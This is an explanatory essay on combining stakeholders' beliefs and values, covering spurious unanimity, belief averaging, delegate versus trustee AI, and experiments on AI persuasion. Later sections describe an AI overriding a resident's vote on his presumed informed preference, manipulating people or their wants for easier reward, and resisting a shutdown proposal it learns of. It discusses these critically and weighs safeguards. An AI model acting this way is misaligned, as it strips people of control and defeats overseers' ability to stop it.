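Mongin thinks that the organisation should give this agreement no weight. He argues that anyone who recommends a plan to society needs a reason for it, and that people's preference for the plan is not itself a reason, so we have to look at why they prefer it. Here their reasons contradict each other, and an observer who can use only the people's own preferences and reasons has no way to choose between them. The bridge may still be a good idea, but we can't conclude that from the agreement. The argument applies even when everyone reasons perfectly from their own beliefs, as Mongin assumes they do.

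Agreements that rest on contradictory beliefs are easy to construct. Suppose Ana wants to name the town's new square after a poet, and Ben wants to name it after a general. Ana puts the chance of a flood this year at 0.4, and Ben puts it at 0.1. The system proposes to choose the poet if the river floods or if a die comes up 1 or 2, and the general otherwise. Ana gives the poet a chance of 0.4 + 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.6. Ben gives the poet a chance of 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.4. Each therefore sees a 60 per cent chance of getting their choice, so both prefer this to tossing a coin. Mongin shows that, under Savage's assumptions, two people have infinitely many agreements of this sort if they differ in any of their probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders.

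### Why respecting every agreement leads to dictatorship

A designer might still want the system to follow every unanimous preference, spurious or not. Hylland and Zeckhauser in 1979, and Mongin in 1995, proved that this has a high price. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, summarises their results and extends them. Roughly, they assume that:

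- each stakeholder maximises expected utility, using their own probabilities and utilities;
- the system does the same, using a single set of probabilities and a single utility function;
- whenever every stakeholder finds one plan at least as good as another, so does the system;
- the stakeholders disagree about some probabilities;
- each stakeholder cares about something that leaves all the others indifferent.

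Under these conditions, the system has to ignore somebody. If it serves only two people, the other one becomes a dictator.

The flood tickets from earlier show why. A ticket pays Ana 10 if the river floods, and Ben doesn't care whether she buys one. She wants it at any price below 4, so the system must rank buying at those prices at least as high as not buying. Above 4 she doesn't want it, so the system must rank not buying at least as high as buying. If the system gives any weight to Ana's money, it must therefore value her ticket at exactly 4, which puts the chance of a flood at 0.4. The same argument applied to Ben's tickets gives 0.1. The system has only one probability for a flood, so it must give one of the two people a weight of zero. If we also require it to favour a plan whenever one person wants it and nobody minds, neither weight can be zero, so no rule meets all the requirements.

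A system that averaged the two forecasts would value every ticket at 2.5, so it would stop Ana from buying one at 3, even though she wants it and Ben does not object.

So a designer has to give something up. According to Mongin, most writers keep the requirement that the system should have coherent beliefs and values of its own, and drop the requirement that it should respect every agreement. Critch and Russell's rule keeps the second requirement and drops the first. A system that follows it has no forecast of its own, and judges Ana's ticket by her beliefs and Ben's by his. This lets the system respect every agreement without ignoring anyone, but it also means the system would approve the duel.

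### Vague beliefs make it worse

The conflict may disappear if people hold their beliefs less precisely. Nakamura describes an earlier result of this kind by Danan and colleagues. It applies to people who consider a set of probabilities plausible and prefer one plan to another only if it does at least as well under all of them. The system can then give everyone some weight as long as their sets overlap. If Ana's range is 0.2 to 0.5 and Ben's is 0.1 to 0.25, the system can use the probabilities from 0.2 to 0.25.

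But people usually find some probabilities more plausible than others, and Nakamura proves that once the model allows for this, there must be a probability that everyone considers most plausible, not just some overlap. If Ana considers 0.4 most plausible and Ben considers 0.39 most plausible, the system must ignore one of them, even if they agree about everything else.

Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, found that spurious unanimity can arise even when people have the same vague beliefs. They studied people who decline to judge. Their principle, which seems harmless, is that if nobody is willing to say that one plan is at least as good as another, the system shouldn't rank them that way either.

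In their example, two politicians compare a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0 to both. The reform gives Ann 30 in state A and −70 in state B, and it gives Bob −70 in state A and 30 in state B. Both think the probability of state A could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. At 0.8, Ann expects 10 from the reform, so she can't say that the status quo is at least as good. At 0.2, Bob expects 10, so he can't say so either. The principle then forbids the system to say so. Yet the average of their utilities under the reform is −20 in both states, so a system that counted them equally would rank the status quo higher whatever the probability of state A.

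Ann and Bob gave the same non-answer by relying on opposite ends of a range they share. Kurata and Nakamura prove that a system that always follows the principle can give weight only to the values of people who share one exact probability, or to those of a single person. They recommend applying the principle only where people rank the relevant outcomes alike. Even then, the principle restricts what the system may believe. Suppose the reform would give both politicians 30 in state A and −70 in state B, so it is worth having if the probability of A is at least 0.7. Ann's range for that probability is 0.6 to 0.8, and Bob's is 0.2 to 0.3. Neither can say that the reform is at least as good as the status quo, so the system may not adopt a probability of 0.8 and recommend the reform.

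### Which agreements to respect

Most of the proposed repairs keep unanimity but narrow the cases in which it counts. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) apply it only when everyone assigns the same probabilities to a plan's possible results, as with a plan that depends on a fair coin. The duel doesn't qualify because the two men assign different probabilities to its results. Gilboa and colleagues argue only that society can't use the men's agreement to justify the duel, not that the duel should be stopped.

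Gilboa and colleagues prove that, with this small change, the system's probabilities must be a weighted average of the stakeholders' probabilities, and its utilities must be a weighted sum of theirs. Further conditions are needed to guarantee that all the weights are positive. The proof starts with an event to which everyone gives a probability of one half. Everyone is then indifferent between winning a prize if the event happens and winning the same prize if it doesn't. The system has to be indifferent too, so it must also give the event a probability of one half. With equal weights, the system gives each duellist an even chance and ranks the duel below going home.

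*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposed a more permissive test. As before, everyone affected must prefer the plan by their own beliefs. There must also be at least one belief that would lead all of them to prefer the plan if they shared it, though nobody has to hold that belief.

Many useful deals between people who disagree pass this test. In one of the paper's examples, Agnes has an idea for a company that will make 10 million dollars if it succeeds and lose 1 million if it fails. She puts the chance of success at 0.9 but won't risk her own money. Barry, an investor who doesn't mind risk, puts it at 0.3. He offers to pay the million in return for half the profit, which gives him an expected gain of 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.8 million dollars. Agnes would accept this deal even if she shared Barry's forecast, so its appeal doesn't depend on their disagreement.

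The bet on the cake fails. A whole cake is worth 30 to Alice and half a cake is worth 20, so she prefers the bet only if she thinks that the chance of red is above 2/3. Bob prefers it only if he thinks that the chance of red is below 1/3. No single belief satisfies both conditions. If they shared a belief that put the chance of red at $r$, they would expect

$$30r + 30(1-r) = 30$$

between them, compared with 40 from splitting the cake.

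The 2013 paper also gives an equivalent test that doesn't use probabilities. A plan passes only if, however we weight the people affected, their weighted total is higher than under the alternative in at least one possible state of the world. The bet fails because, with equal weights, its total is lower than the total from splitting the cake, whether the cake is red or green. A system can therefore apply the test if it knows what each result is worth to each person, even if it doesn't know what they believe. This is useful when people have a reason to lie about their beliefs, as Alice did.

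The river-gauge deal between Ana and the Ben who doubts the flood does better. It passes when we compare it with tossing a coin, even in the version where the reading changes neither forecast. Ana prefers the deal to the coin toss, and Ben would too if he adopted her beliefs, because he also counts a flood as 50.

When people have identical values, any plan they all prefer passes the test, because any one person's beliefs would justify it to everyone. An agreement can fail the test only if the people differ in their values as well as their beliefs. So a system that can identify the source of a disagreement can also determine whether this kind of spurious unanimity is a risk.

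The test has a loophole, which Gilboa and colleagues (2013) point out themselves. Suppose someone adds a clause to the bet on the cake under which the baker will give Alice and Bob a whole cake each if the cake turns out to be blue. Neither thinks a blue cake is possible. But if they both gave blue a probability of 0.6, and red and green 0.2 each, they would each expect 24 from the bet and prefer it to splitting, so the bet now passes the test even though nobody holds those beliefs.

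An obvious response is to allow only beliefs that lie between those of the stakeholders, as the economists Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong do in a related test. Gilboa and colleagues hesitate to do this because when stakeholders contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and all of them might be. Billot and Qu (2021), in *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, propose a "belief-proof" condition that limits unanimity to beliefs that society can consider reasonable, which would presumably exclude blue cakes. They prove that this condition is equivalent to averaging beliefs and values separately. This gives the same kind of system as the 2004 paper, though they derive it differently.

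### Whose judgement counts?

Alice might reasonably object to this. The cake belongs to her and Bob, they know what each other believes, and after talking it over, they both still want to bet. By her own beliefs, she is 7 worse off if the system insists on splitting the cake, and the system justifies the split using a shared belief that neither of them holds.

Mongin doesn't fully answer her. He attacks the principle that a shared preference should settle what an impartial observer thinks best. He distinguishes this from the democratic principle that a decision is legitimate because the people made it. He thinks spurious unanimity is probably a problem for the democratic principle too, but not a reason to abandon it. A system that works for Alice and Bob may be closer to an agent carrying out their decision than to an observer judging what is good for them.

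The case against honouring the bet starts from a difference between beliefs and tastes. If Alice prefers apples and Bob prefers bananas, they can trade fruit and both benefit without either being mistaken. But when two people trade because their forecasts conflict, at least one forecast must be wrong. Gilboa and colleagues also show that if a trade fails their test, two people who accept it reveal enough for a bookmaker to offer them another bet that both will accept, even after the bookmaker takes a fee.

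This side of the argument is stronger when an AI system is searching for compromises. If two people happen to agree on a plan, their agreement is some evidence that the plan is good. Agreement is much weaker evidence when a system has searched thousands of plans for one that everybody will sign, because the stakeholders' disagreements guarantee that some plans will work as bets, which each side accepts because it expects to win. A system that looks only for agreement may produce plans like the one for naming the square, which settles an argument about poets and generals by exploiting a disagreement about the river.

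Mongin also applies his argument to cases where nobody is uncertain about anything. Suppose everyone knows the bridge will end the traditional way of life and make poor people more comfortable. The "cynics" want the first result and dislike the second, the "sentimentalists" feel the reverse, and both groups think the bridge is worth it on balance. Mongin says this unanimity is spurious too, which seems much less convincing. Both groups know exactly what they will get and prefer it to having no bridge, as in any political coalition, and nobody will discover that they were wrong.

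It also matters who bears the loss. Alice and Bob are risking their own cake, but Gilboa and colleagues are most worried about institutions that manage other people's money, such as two pension funds that bet against each other with their members' savings. They imagine a regulator who would ask both parties for a single belief under which neither loses. A system that serves councillors could ask for the same before letting them stake residents' homes on a forecast. For Alice and Bob, it might be enough to show them that no shared belief supports the bet, and then let them decide.

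### What averaging gets wrong

The no-betting test can reject a plan that everyone likes, but it can't choose between plans when people want different things. The town has to either build the barrier or not, so a system that advises the town needs to rank the two options. Averaging provides a complete ranking, which is much of its appeal. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler also had a political motive for seeking an acceptable way to combine everyone's views, since without one a government might feel excused from representing anyone except its own supporters.

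Averages don't fit well with learning, however. Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, note that if we average people's beliefs and then update the average on new evidence, we generally get a different answer than if we let each person update first. That same version of the gauge deal shows how much this can matter. Ana puts the chances of a high reading and of a flood at 0.8 and 0.4, and Ben puts them at 0.2 and 0.1. Before the winter, a system that gives them equal weight puts the chance of a high reading followed by a flood at

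$$\frac{0.8\times0.4 + 0.2\times0.1}{2} = 0.17,$$

and the chance of a high reading at 0.5.

| When the system averages | Chance of a flood after a high reading | After a low reading |
|---|---|---|
| Before the winter | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| After the reading | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Ana and Ben's threshold for building is 0.2, so after a low reading the system's advice depends on when it did the averaging. The top row also treats the gauge as evidence about floods, although both residents say that it isn't. (One can defend that row. A high reading suggests that Ana is the better forecaster, which is why the shifting weights would move towards her.)

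The economist Franz Dietrich avoids the problem by using a geometric average. For two people with equal weight, this means multiplying their probabilities for each outcome, taking the square root and rescaling the results to add up to one. Ana's 0.4 and Ben's 0.1 then give about 0.21, whichever way the reading turns out and whenever the system does the calculation.

No kind of average can recover evidence that people hold separately. Mongin gives the example of an urn in which only a few of the balls are white, say one in ten. Two people each draw a ball in private and put it back, and we want to know whether the number of white balls drawn was even. Someone who drew a white ball will say the chance is 0.1, because the number is even only if the other person also drew one. If both say 0.1, then both drew a white ball and the number was certainly even, but a system that averaged their answers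 would report 0.1.

Pivato and Tchouante use the term *complementary ignorance* for cases where people agree only because each of them lacks what the others know. To adapt their example, suppose the old embankment has a single leak, which is in the north section with probability 0.1 and in the east, south or west section with probability 0.3 each. Ana learns that it is in the north or the east, Ben that it is in the north or the south, and the system that it is in the north or the west. All three now give the north section a probability of 0.25, so they all want to send the repair crew somewhere else. The residents' beliefs about the north section match, so this counts as genuine agreement under the 2004 condition, and the system must go along with it. But if any two of them had shared what they learned, they could have worked out that the leak was in the north.

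Pivato and Tchouante conclude that it is a mistake to settle beliefs and values with the same theorem, because what to believe is a question about evidence and how to weigh people's interests is a question of ethics. Their solution relies on events to which almost everyone gives nearly the same probability, whatever else they believe. Measure the river to a thousandth of a millimetre, for instance, and hardly anyone will have a view on whether the last digit is even. If the system has to respect unanimity only for plans that depend on events like these, its utility function must still be a weighted sum of the stakeholders' utilities, but its beliefs are left open. It could then form its beliefs by pooling people's evidence. (The paper also offers a separate condition on beliefs. For people with exact probabilities it leads back to averaging, but a designer can reject it and keep the result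 about values.)

Averaging can also overrule an agreement that harms nobody. Suppose a father is paying for his two children's degrees. His daughter wants to study medicine and his son wants to study law. For each child, the degree they want is worth 10 if they finish it and nothing if they fail. Accountancy, which either could certainly finish, is worth 6. Each child is 90 per cent sure of finishing the degree they want but gives the other only a 20 per cent chance, and neither minds what the other studies. Each expects 9 from the degree they want, so they agree that both should study what they choose.

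If the father averages their beliefs, he gives each of them a 55 per cent chance of finishing. The degrees they want are then worth 5.5 each, so he pays for two courses in accountancy. The daughter loses her place in medicine because of her brother's low opinion of her, although she probably knows far more about her own abilities than he does. Their agreement passes the no-betting test, since it would suit them both if they both believed that each had a 90 per cent chance. The father could do better by trusting each child more about their own prospects, but the 2004 theorem rules this out because it requires the same weights for every event.

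### When every condition passes and the policy fails

People can also agree on a conclusion while disagreeing about every step that leads to it. Suppose a barrier will work only if the ground is firm enough, the builders finish before winter, and the barrier doesn't push water into the next street. Three councillors have the same values, and all think the barrier is worth building if its chance of working is above 0.2. Each doubts a different condition. The last column shows the product of each councillor's three chances, assuming the conditions are independent.

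| | Firm ground | Finished in time | Next street stays dry | Barrier works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cara | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.08 |
| Dan | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.08 |
| Eve | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Average | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.08 |

If the councillors vote on the conditions separately, each passes by two votes to one, which suggests that the town should build the barrier, but they unanimously reject the barrier if they vote on it directly. Averaging doesn't help, because the result depends on what the system averages. The average of the three final forecasts is 0.08, well below the threshold, but multiplying the average forecasts for the conditions gives 0.63³, or about 0.25, which is above it.

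Mongin's worry about conflicting reasons applies here, since every reason for voting no is rejected by two of the three councillors. Yet the unanimous vote passes the no-betting test, because all three would reject the barrier if they shared the beliefs of any one of them.

The right result depends on where the doubts come from. If Cara has tested the ground, Dan has worked with these builders and Eve has modelled the drains, while the other two councillors are only guessing on each question, then all three doubts are well founded. The barrier's chance of working is then 0.1³, or one in a thousand. But if each doubter has missed a reassuring report that the other two have read, the chance is 0.9³, or about 0.73, and the town should build. The votes are the same in both cases, so the system has to ask each councillor what their doubt is based on before it counts anything. If they share their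 evidence and still hold the same forecasts, following the unanimous vote seems the better choice, since building would mean acting on a combined forecast that all three reject.

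## When may a system correct or override a belief it thinks is false?

Suppose a system concludes that Ben opposes the barrier only because he underestimates the chance of a flood. He puts it at 0.1, but the evidence supports 0.4, which would make the barrier worth twice its cost to him. The system could respond in at least four ways.

| Response | What the system does | What it has to get right |
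|---|---|---|
| Do as he asks | Records his no | What he is asking for |
| Tell him the evidence | Shows him the river survey and leaves the vote to him | The evidence, and preferably why he doubts the flood |
| Recommend what he would want if informed | Advises him to vote yes | The chance of a flood, and how much he would lose in one |
| Act on that informed preference without him | Counts him as a yes | All of the above, and that he has no other reason to vote no |

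Telling him the evidence is safer than recommending a vote if the system has mistaken one Ben for the other. The Ben on the hill can read the survey, agree with it and still vote no. Advice to vote yes would be wrong for him, but he could ignore it, whereas he would have no chance to object if the system counted him as a yes.

### The case for informed preferences

Ben's *informed preference* is what he would want if he had the facts and reasoned well. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, compares it with other things an AI system might follow, such as a person's instructions or the preferences their behaviour reveals. People sometimes ask for things that will harm them because they don't know the consequences. A system that followed informed preferences would avoid many of these mistakes, and Gabriel thinks it might come closer to what people really want.

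Harsanyi, whose theorem about adding up utilities came up earlier, held a similar view. He thought the preferences that should count are a person's "true" ones, roughly those they would have if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned carefully. In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", or what people would want if they knew more, were more rational and had longer to think.

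The argument for correcting or overriding an apparently false belief is strongest when a preference is only a means to something else. Ben cares about his house and his money, so if his forecast is wrong, following his vote defeats its purpose.

Some AI systems already work roughly like this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite the Lunar Lander assistant, which acted on what players were trying to do, as an example of aiming at informed preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) suggests that methods that correct for cognitive biases, such as the model of the walker tempted by doughnuts, might be another example. But the town lacks two advantages that the Lunar Lander researchers had. They could learn from practice tasks with known goals, and everyone could see within seconds whether the spacecraft had landed safely.

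### Who is wrong when they disagree?

A system that is usually right can still often be wrong when it corrects people. Suppose it answers 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, Ben answers 80 per cent correctly, and their mistakes are independent. The system is right and Ben wrong in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18 per cent of cases, while Ben is right and the system wrong in 0.1 × 0.8 = 8 per cent. If the system corrected Ben whenever they disagreed, almost a third of its corrections would replace a true belief with a false one. On questions about his own house, Ben might be right 95 per cent of the time, and if the system were still right 90 per cent of the time, Ben would be right in about two thirds of their disagreements.

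Maximizing expected utility can also lead the system to override Ben when it thinks he is probably right. Suppose it gives a 60% chance that his estimate of 0.1 is correct and a 40% chance that its own estimate of 0.4 is. Its weighted estimate is then 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.22, which is above Ben's threshold of 0.2, so it should count him as a yes. That is correct if he cares only about the flood and the bill. But at that estimate the barrier is worth 11 to him and his bill is 10, so he gains only 1, and the reversal of his vote by a machine may well matter more to him than that.

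### A guess that nobody can check

If the system counts Ben as a yes, nobody will find out how he would have voted had he seen the evidence. Gabriel points out that a designer who wants informed preferences has to apply a "corrective lens" to the preferences people show, so the approach no longer relies on observation alone. Showing Ben the survey would test the system's guess. The system could also record how many residents voted as it had predicted after they saw the evidence, which would give the town some idea of how far to trust its predictions.

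There may also be no single answer to what Ben would want. If he watches film of the last flood, he may raise his forecast, but seeing his neighbours' ruined kitchens may also make him mind floods more. That second change could come from better information or from pressure. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that informed preferences can account for changes that come from learning, but can't determine what a system should do about genuine changes in value, where the later preferences are no more rational than the earlier ones. They also say it is far from clear how to put an ideal like Yudkowsky's into practice.

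The claim that people would agree if they understood is also a convenient excuse for overriding them. A developer who stood to profit from the barrier could have the system attribute every objection to ignorance, and nobody could disprove this from the votes alone. A partial remedy would be to require the system to identify the false belief, give its evidence, and predict what the person would do after seeing that evidence.

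Correcting people's beliefs also doesn't protect others from what those people want. Gabriel notes that, according to the philosopher David Hume, someone could be fully informed, reason soundly and still have any aim, including harming themselves or someone else. A system that followed people's informed preferences would therefore still need limits on what it would do for them.

### Why consent matters even if the system is right

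Ben's vote is evidence of what he wants, but it also gives him a share of control over what the town does. A system that counted him as a yes would take that share away, even if it were right about the river and about what Ben wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general-purpose assistant should follow the ideal of a good assistant rather than try to optimise someone's life. When a choice is hard, the assistant helps the person make the best-informed choice they can and doesn't pretend to know which option is better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the standards for systems that serve many people to come from mutual agreement.

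People can give consent in advance. Residents might authorise a system to close the sluice gates when the river rises at night, because nobody would have time to vote. Gabriel makes a similar point about machines that act too fast for anyone to direct them continuously. But the barrier takes months to build, so the town can ask Ben what he thinks.

When there is time to ask Ben, telling him the evidence achieves almost everything that overriding him would. If the system is right about the river and about Ben, and he trusts the evidence, he will change his vote. If he still votes no, the system may have been wrong about him, or he may distrust the evidence. Neither is a good reason to count his vote as a yes. The case is harder if he distrusts good evidence and his vote puts other people's homes at risk. But the town would then be overruling him to protect those people, and it should say so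 instead of claiming to act on his behalf.

### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists have long argued about a similar choice between a *delegate*, who votes as the people they represent would vote, and a *trustee*, who uses their own judgement about what is best. Edmund Burke defended the trustee in 1774, when he told the electors of Bristol that a representative who sacrifices his judgement to their opinion betrays them. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and Bakker, 2025) compares the two roles in language models, partly out of concern about *sycophancy*, the tendency of models to endorse what users already believe instead of telling them the truth.

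The researchers had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary Americans. They then chose policy proposals of two kinds. Some were contested, such as raising the minimum wage or increasing immigration. Five others were on subjects where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and carbon emissions. Four models took part: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku. As a delegate, a model predicted how each imaginary person would vote. As a trustee, it scored how well a yes and a no would work out for that person, from 0 to 100, in each of six five-year periods. The researchers combined the scores as

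$$U(\alpha) = \sum_{t=0}^{5} \alpha^t u_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the score for period $t$ and a value of $\alpha$ close to 1 gives the distant future nearly as much weight as the present. The trustee voted for the option with the higher total. (A second version used one score for the short term and one for the long term.) The researchers also asked each model for its own view of every proposal, without mentioning any voter.

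On the contested proposals, trustees that gave most weight to the long term voted more often in line with the model's own view. Fulay and colleagues report that the share of matching votes rose from 57 to 72 per cent for Claude Sonnet and from 63 to 83 per cent for GPT-4o. Across the four models, support for more immigration rose from 59 to 92 per cent. The models' own views tended to be liberal, so the votes of Republican profiles changed most. The table shows the percentage of votes on contested proposals that matched the model's own view.

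| Profiles | Delegate | Long-term trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Republican | 19 | 62 |
| Independent | 78 | 81 |
| Democratic | 92 | 86 |
| Income under $50,000 | 54 | 76 |
| Income over $100,000 | 73 | 78 |

Trustees mostly moved towards the experts on the proposals with an expert consensus. Support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75 per cent to nearly 100, and Republican profiles agreed with the experts 87 per cent of the time, up from 68. Fulay and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, with trustees making better-informed decisions on settled questions but more biased ones on open questions.

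The results don't clearly show that trustees are better informed, though. Every model's own view matched the expert consensus on all five subjects, so a trustee that simply voted for that view would have produced both results. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would need questions on which the model disagrees with the expert consensus. In one exception, on tariffs, GPT-4o mini's agreement with the experts fell from 64 per cent as a delegate to 3 per cent as a trustee, apparently because its scores depended on how the researchers phrased the proposal.

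The voters were imaginary, so nobody could check whether the delegates had predicted them correctly or the trustees had served them well. The models are also at least a generation old. And the trustees estimated each person's welfare rather than what that person would want if they knew more. A trustee that votes for more immigration on behalf of a Republican may have replaced his values as well as his beliefs. A closer test of informed preferences would keep the voter's values fixed, change one belief and see how the vote changed.

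The bias should still worry anyone who wants a system to act on Ben's informed preference. If the underlying model is biased towards flood barriers, the system may predict that every resident would want one after enough thought. Fulay and colleagues add that a widespread move to trustees could concentrate power in the companies that supply the models, and that many systems might make the same mistakes.

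### How well can an AI system change someone's mind?

A system that models why someone believes something can use that model to change their mind. Suppose the system knows that Ben doubts the flood because he distrusts the consultants. It could ask an engineer he respects to check the evidence, which seems fair. But it could also use the same knowledge to pick the person most likely to convince him of a false claim.

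A system might also have a reason to change what people want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a system that adds up its rewards across all the tasks people give it. Such a system has an incentive to persuade its users to give it easier tasks. Similarly, a system rewarded for satisfying residents may find it easier to change what Ben wants than to come up with a plan that suits him.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on how persuasive AI systems can be. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The persuader was either a human or an AI system, and nobody told the participants which.

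The human opponents included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics. On the same measure, professional canvassers managed 6.9 points, randomly chosen members of the public 4.7, and the AI systems about 13. Some of the debaters then spent two four-hour sessions practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place. They improved to 9.7 points, but the gain was not statistically significant and they were still about 4 points behind the AI.

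The AI systems seem to have won by supplying more information. They wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters and made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with how many of the partner's claims were false.

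In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking to a professional canvasser.

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared when the researchers offered a new bonus after about four and a half months. This is reassuring about people's lasting opinions but less so about votes, because a persuader only needs Ben's mind to stay changed until he votes.

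The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and a neighbour Ben has known for years might be better at persuading him than a debating champion. The experiments also didn't test whether a model of someone's reasons helps a persuader, so they don't show that diagnosis makes people easier to manipulate. They suggest, though, that a system could out-argue most people without diagnosis.

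### What the 2020 agenda warned about

Critch and Krueger listed manipulation among the possible side effects of the systems they proposed. They meant these as things researchers should watch for, not as forecasts. A system that can predict how a committee will deliberate can also influence the committee's conclusions, even if nobody intends it to. If members tend to follow whoever speaks first, the system could affect the result by choosing whom to brief.

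Another risk is *groupthink*, in which members of a group adjust their beliefs to fit the prevailing view. A mediator could cause this by prioritizing agreement over truth. Its designers may not notice the problem if they measure success by how many people end up agreeing.

Committees could also lose their privacy. Critch and Krueger imagine a member who suspects that the system is working against the committee's wishes and should be shut down. The member may hesitate to propose a shutdown if the system might find out and make itself harder to stop. Critch and Krueger suggest designing the system to ignore private discussions even if it sees them, using methods that researchers developed to stop algorithms from discriminating. But people might not notice a leak if the system didn't act on it, and the system would still have the leaked information if the safeguard later failed.

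The last warning applies even to a system that works well. If it can always find a plan that everyone accepts, people have less reason to find out who is right, and their beliefs may become less accurate over time. Suppose the town wins Ben's vote by lowering his share of the levy, so nobody needs to inspect the old embankment. When the town has to plan an evacuation route a year later, the residents still don't know whether the embankment will hold.

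The worry about manipulation now has experimental support, but the warning about truth-seeking is still only an argument. To test it, researchers could follow groups that use such a system for several decisions and measure whether their forecasts get worse.

### Which safeguards have researchers tested?

One safeguard is to show people what the system thinks they believe and let them correct it. Ben could read "You oppose the barrier because you think a flood is unlikely" and reply that he objects to the levy. The closest test so far was probably of an AI mediator that let people criticise its draft statements before it revised them, but those statements described the group's position, not why each member held a view. Nobody seems to have measured whether people recognise a correct account of their own reasons. Ben might accept a wrong account because it flatters him, or reject an accurate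 one because it mentions his field.

Evidence was what made the AI persuasive in the dialogues about conspiracy theories, so a system that cites evidence may have more influence over Ben even when it is wrong. Citing evidence protects him only if somebody checks it, and the participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were poor at spotting false claims. The researchers checked claims automatically, by extracting them from the conversations and searching the web. They did this only for analysis, but a system could do it before sending each message.

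Telling people that they are talking to an AI doesn't seem to protect them much from persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Limiting the length and speed of messages reduced persuasion by about 4 points, though the researchers were trying to explain the AI's advantage, not design a safeguard. A drawback was that people rated the arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less under these limits.

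Critch and Krueger propose sharing control of the system, for instance by requiring several people's passwords before it can run, or by letting any stakeholder shut it down. Such passwords are ordinary technology and protect against a system acting without permission, but the system could still talk people into giving permission. Stakeholders might also shut it down so often that it became useless.

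A town could also separate diagnosis from decision. One system would work out why residents disagree and publish its findings, and the residents would then vote without the system adjusting or interpreting their votes. The system could not count Ben as a yes, but it could still influence him through what it chose to publish. A second system could check the findings, but the two would probably share biases if they used the same underlying model. No experiment has compared this arrangement with a single system that both diagnoses and decides.
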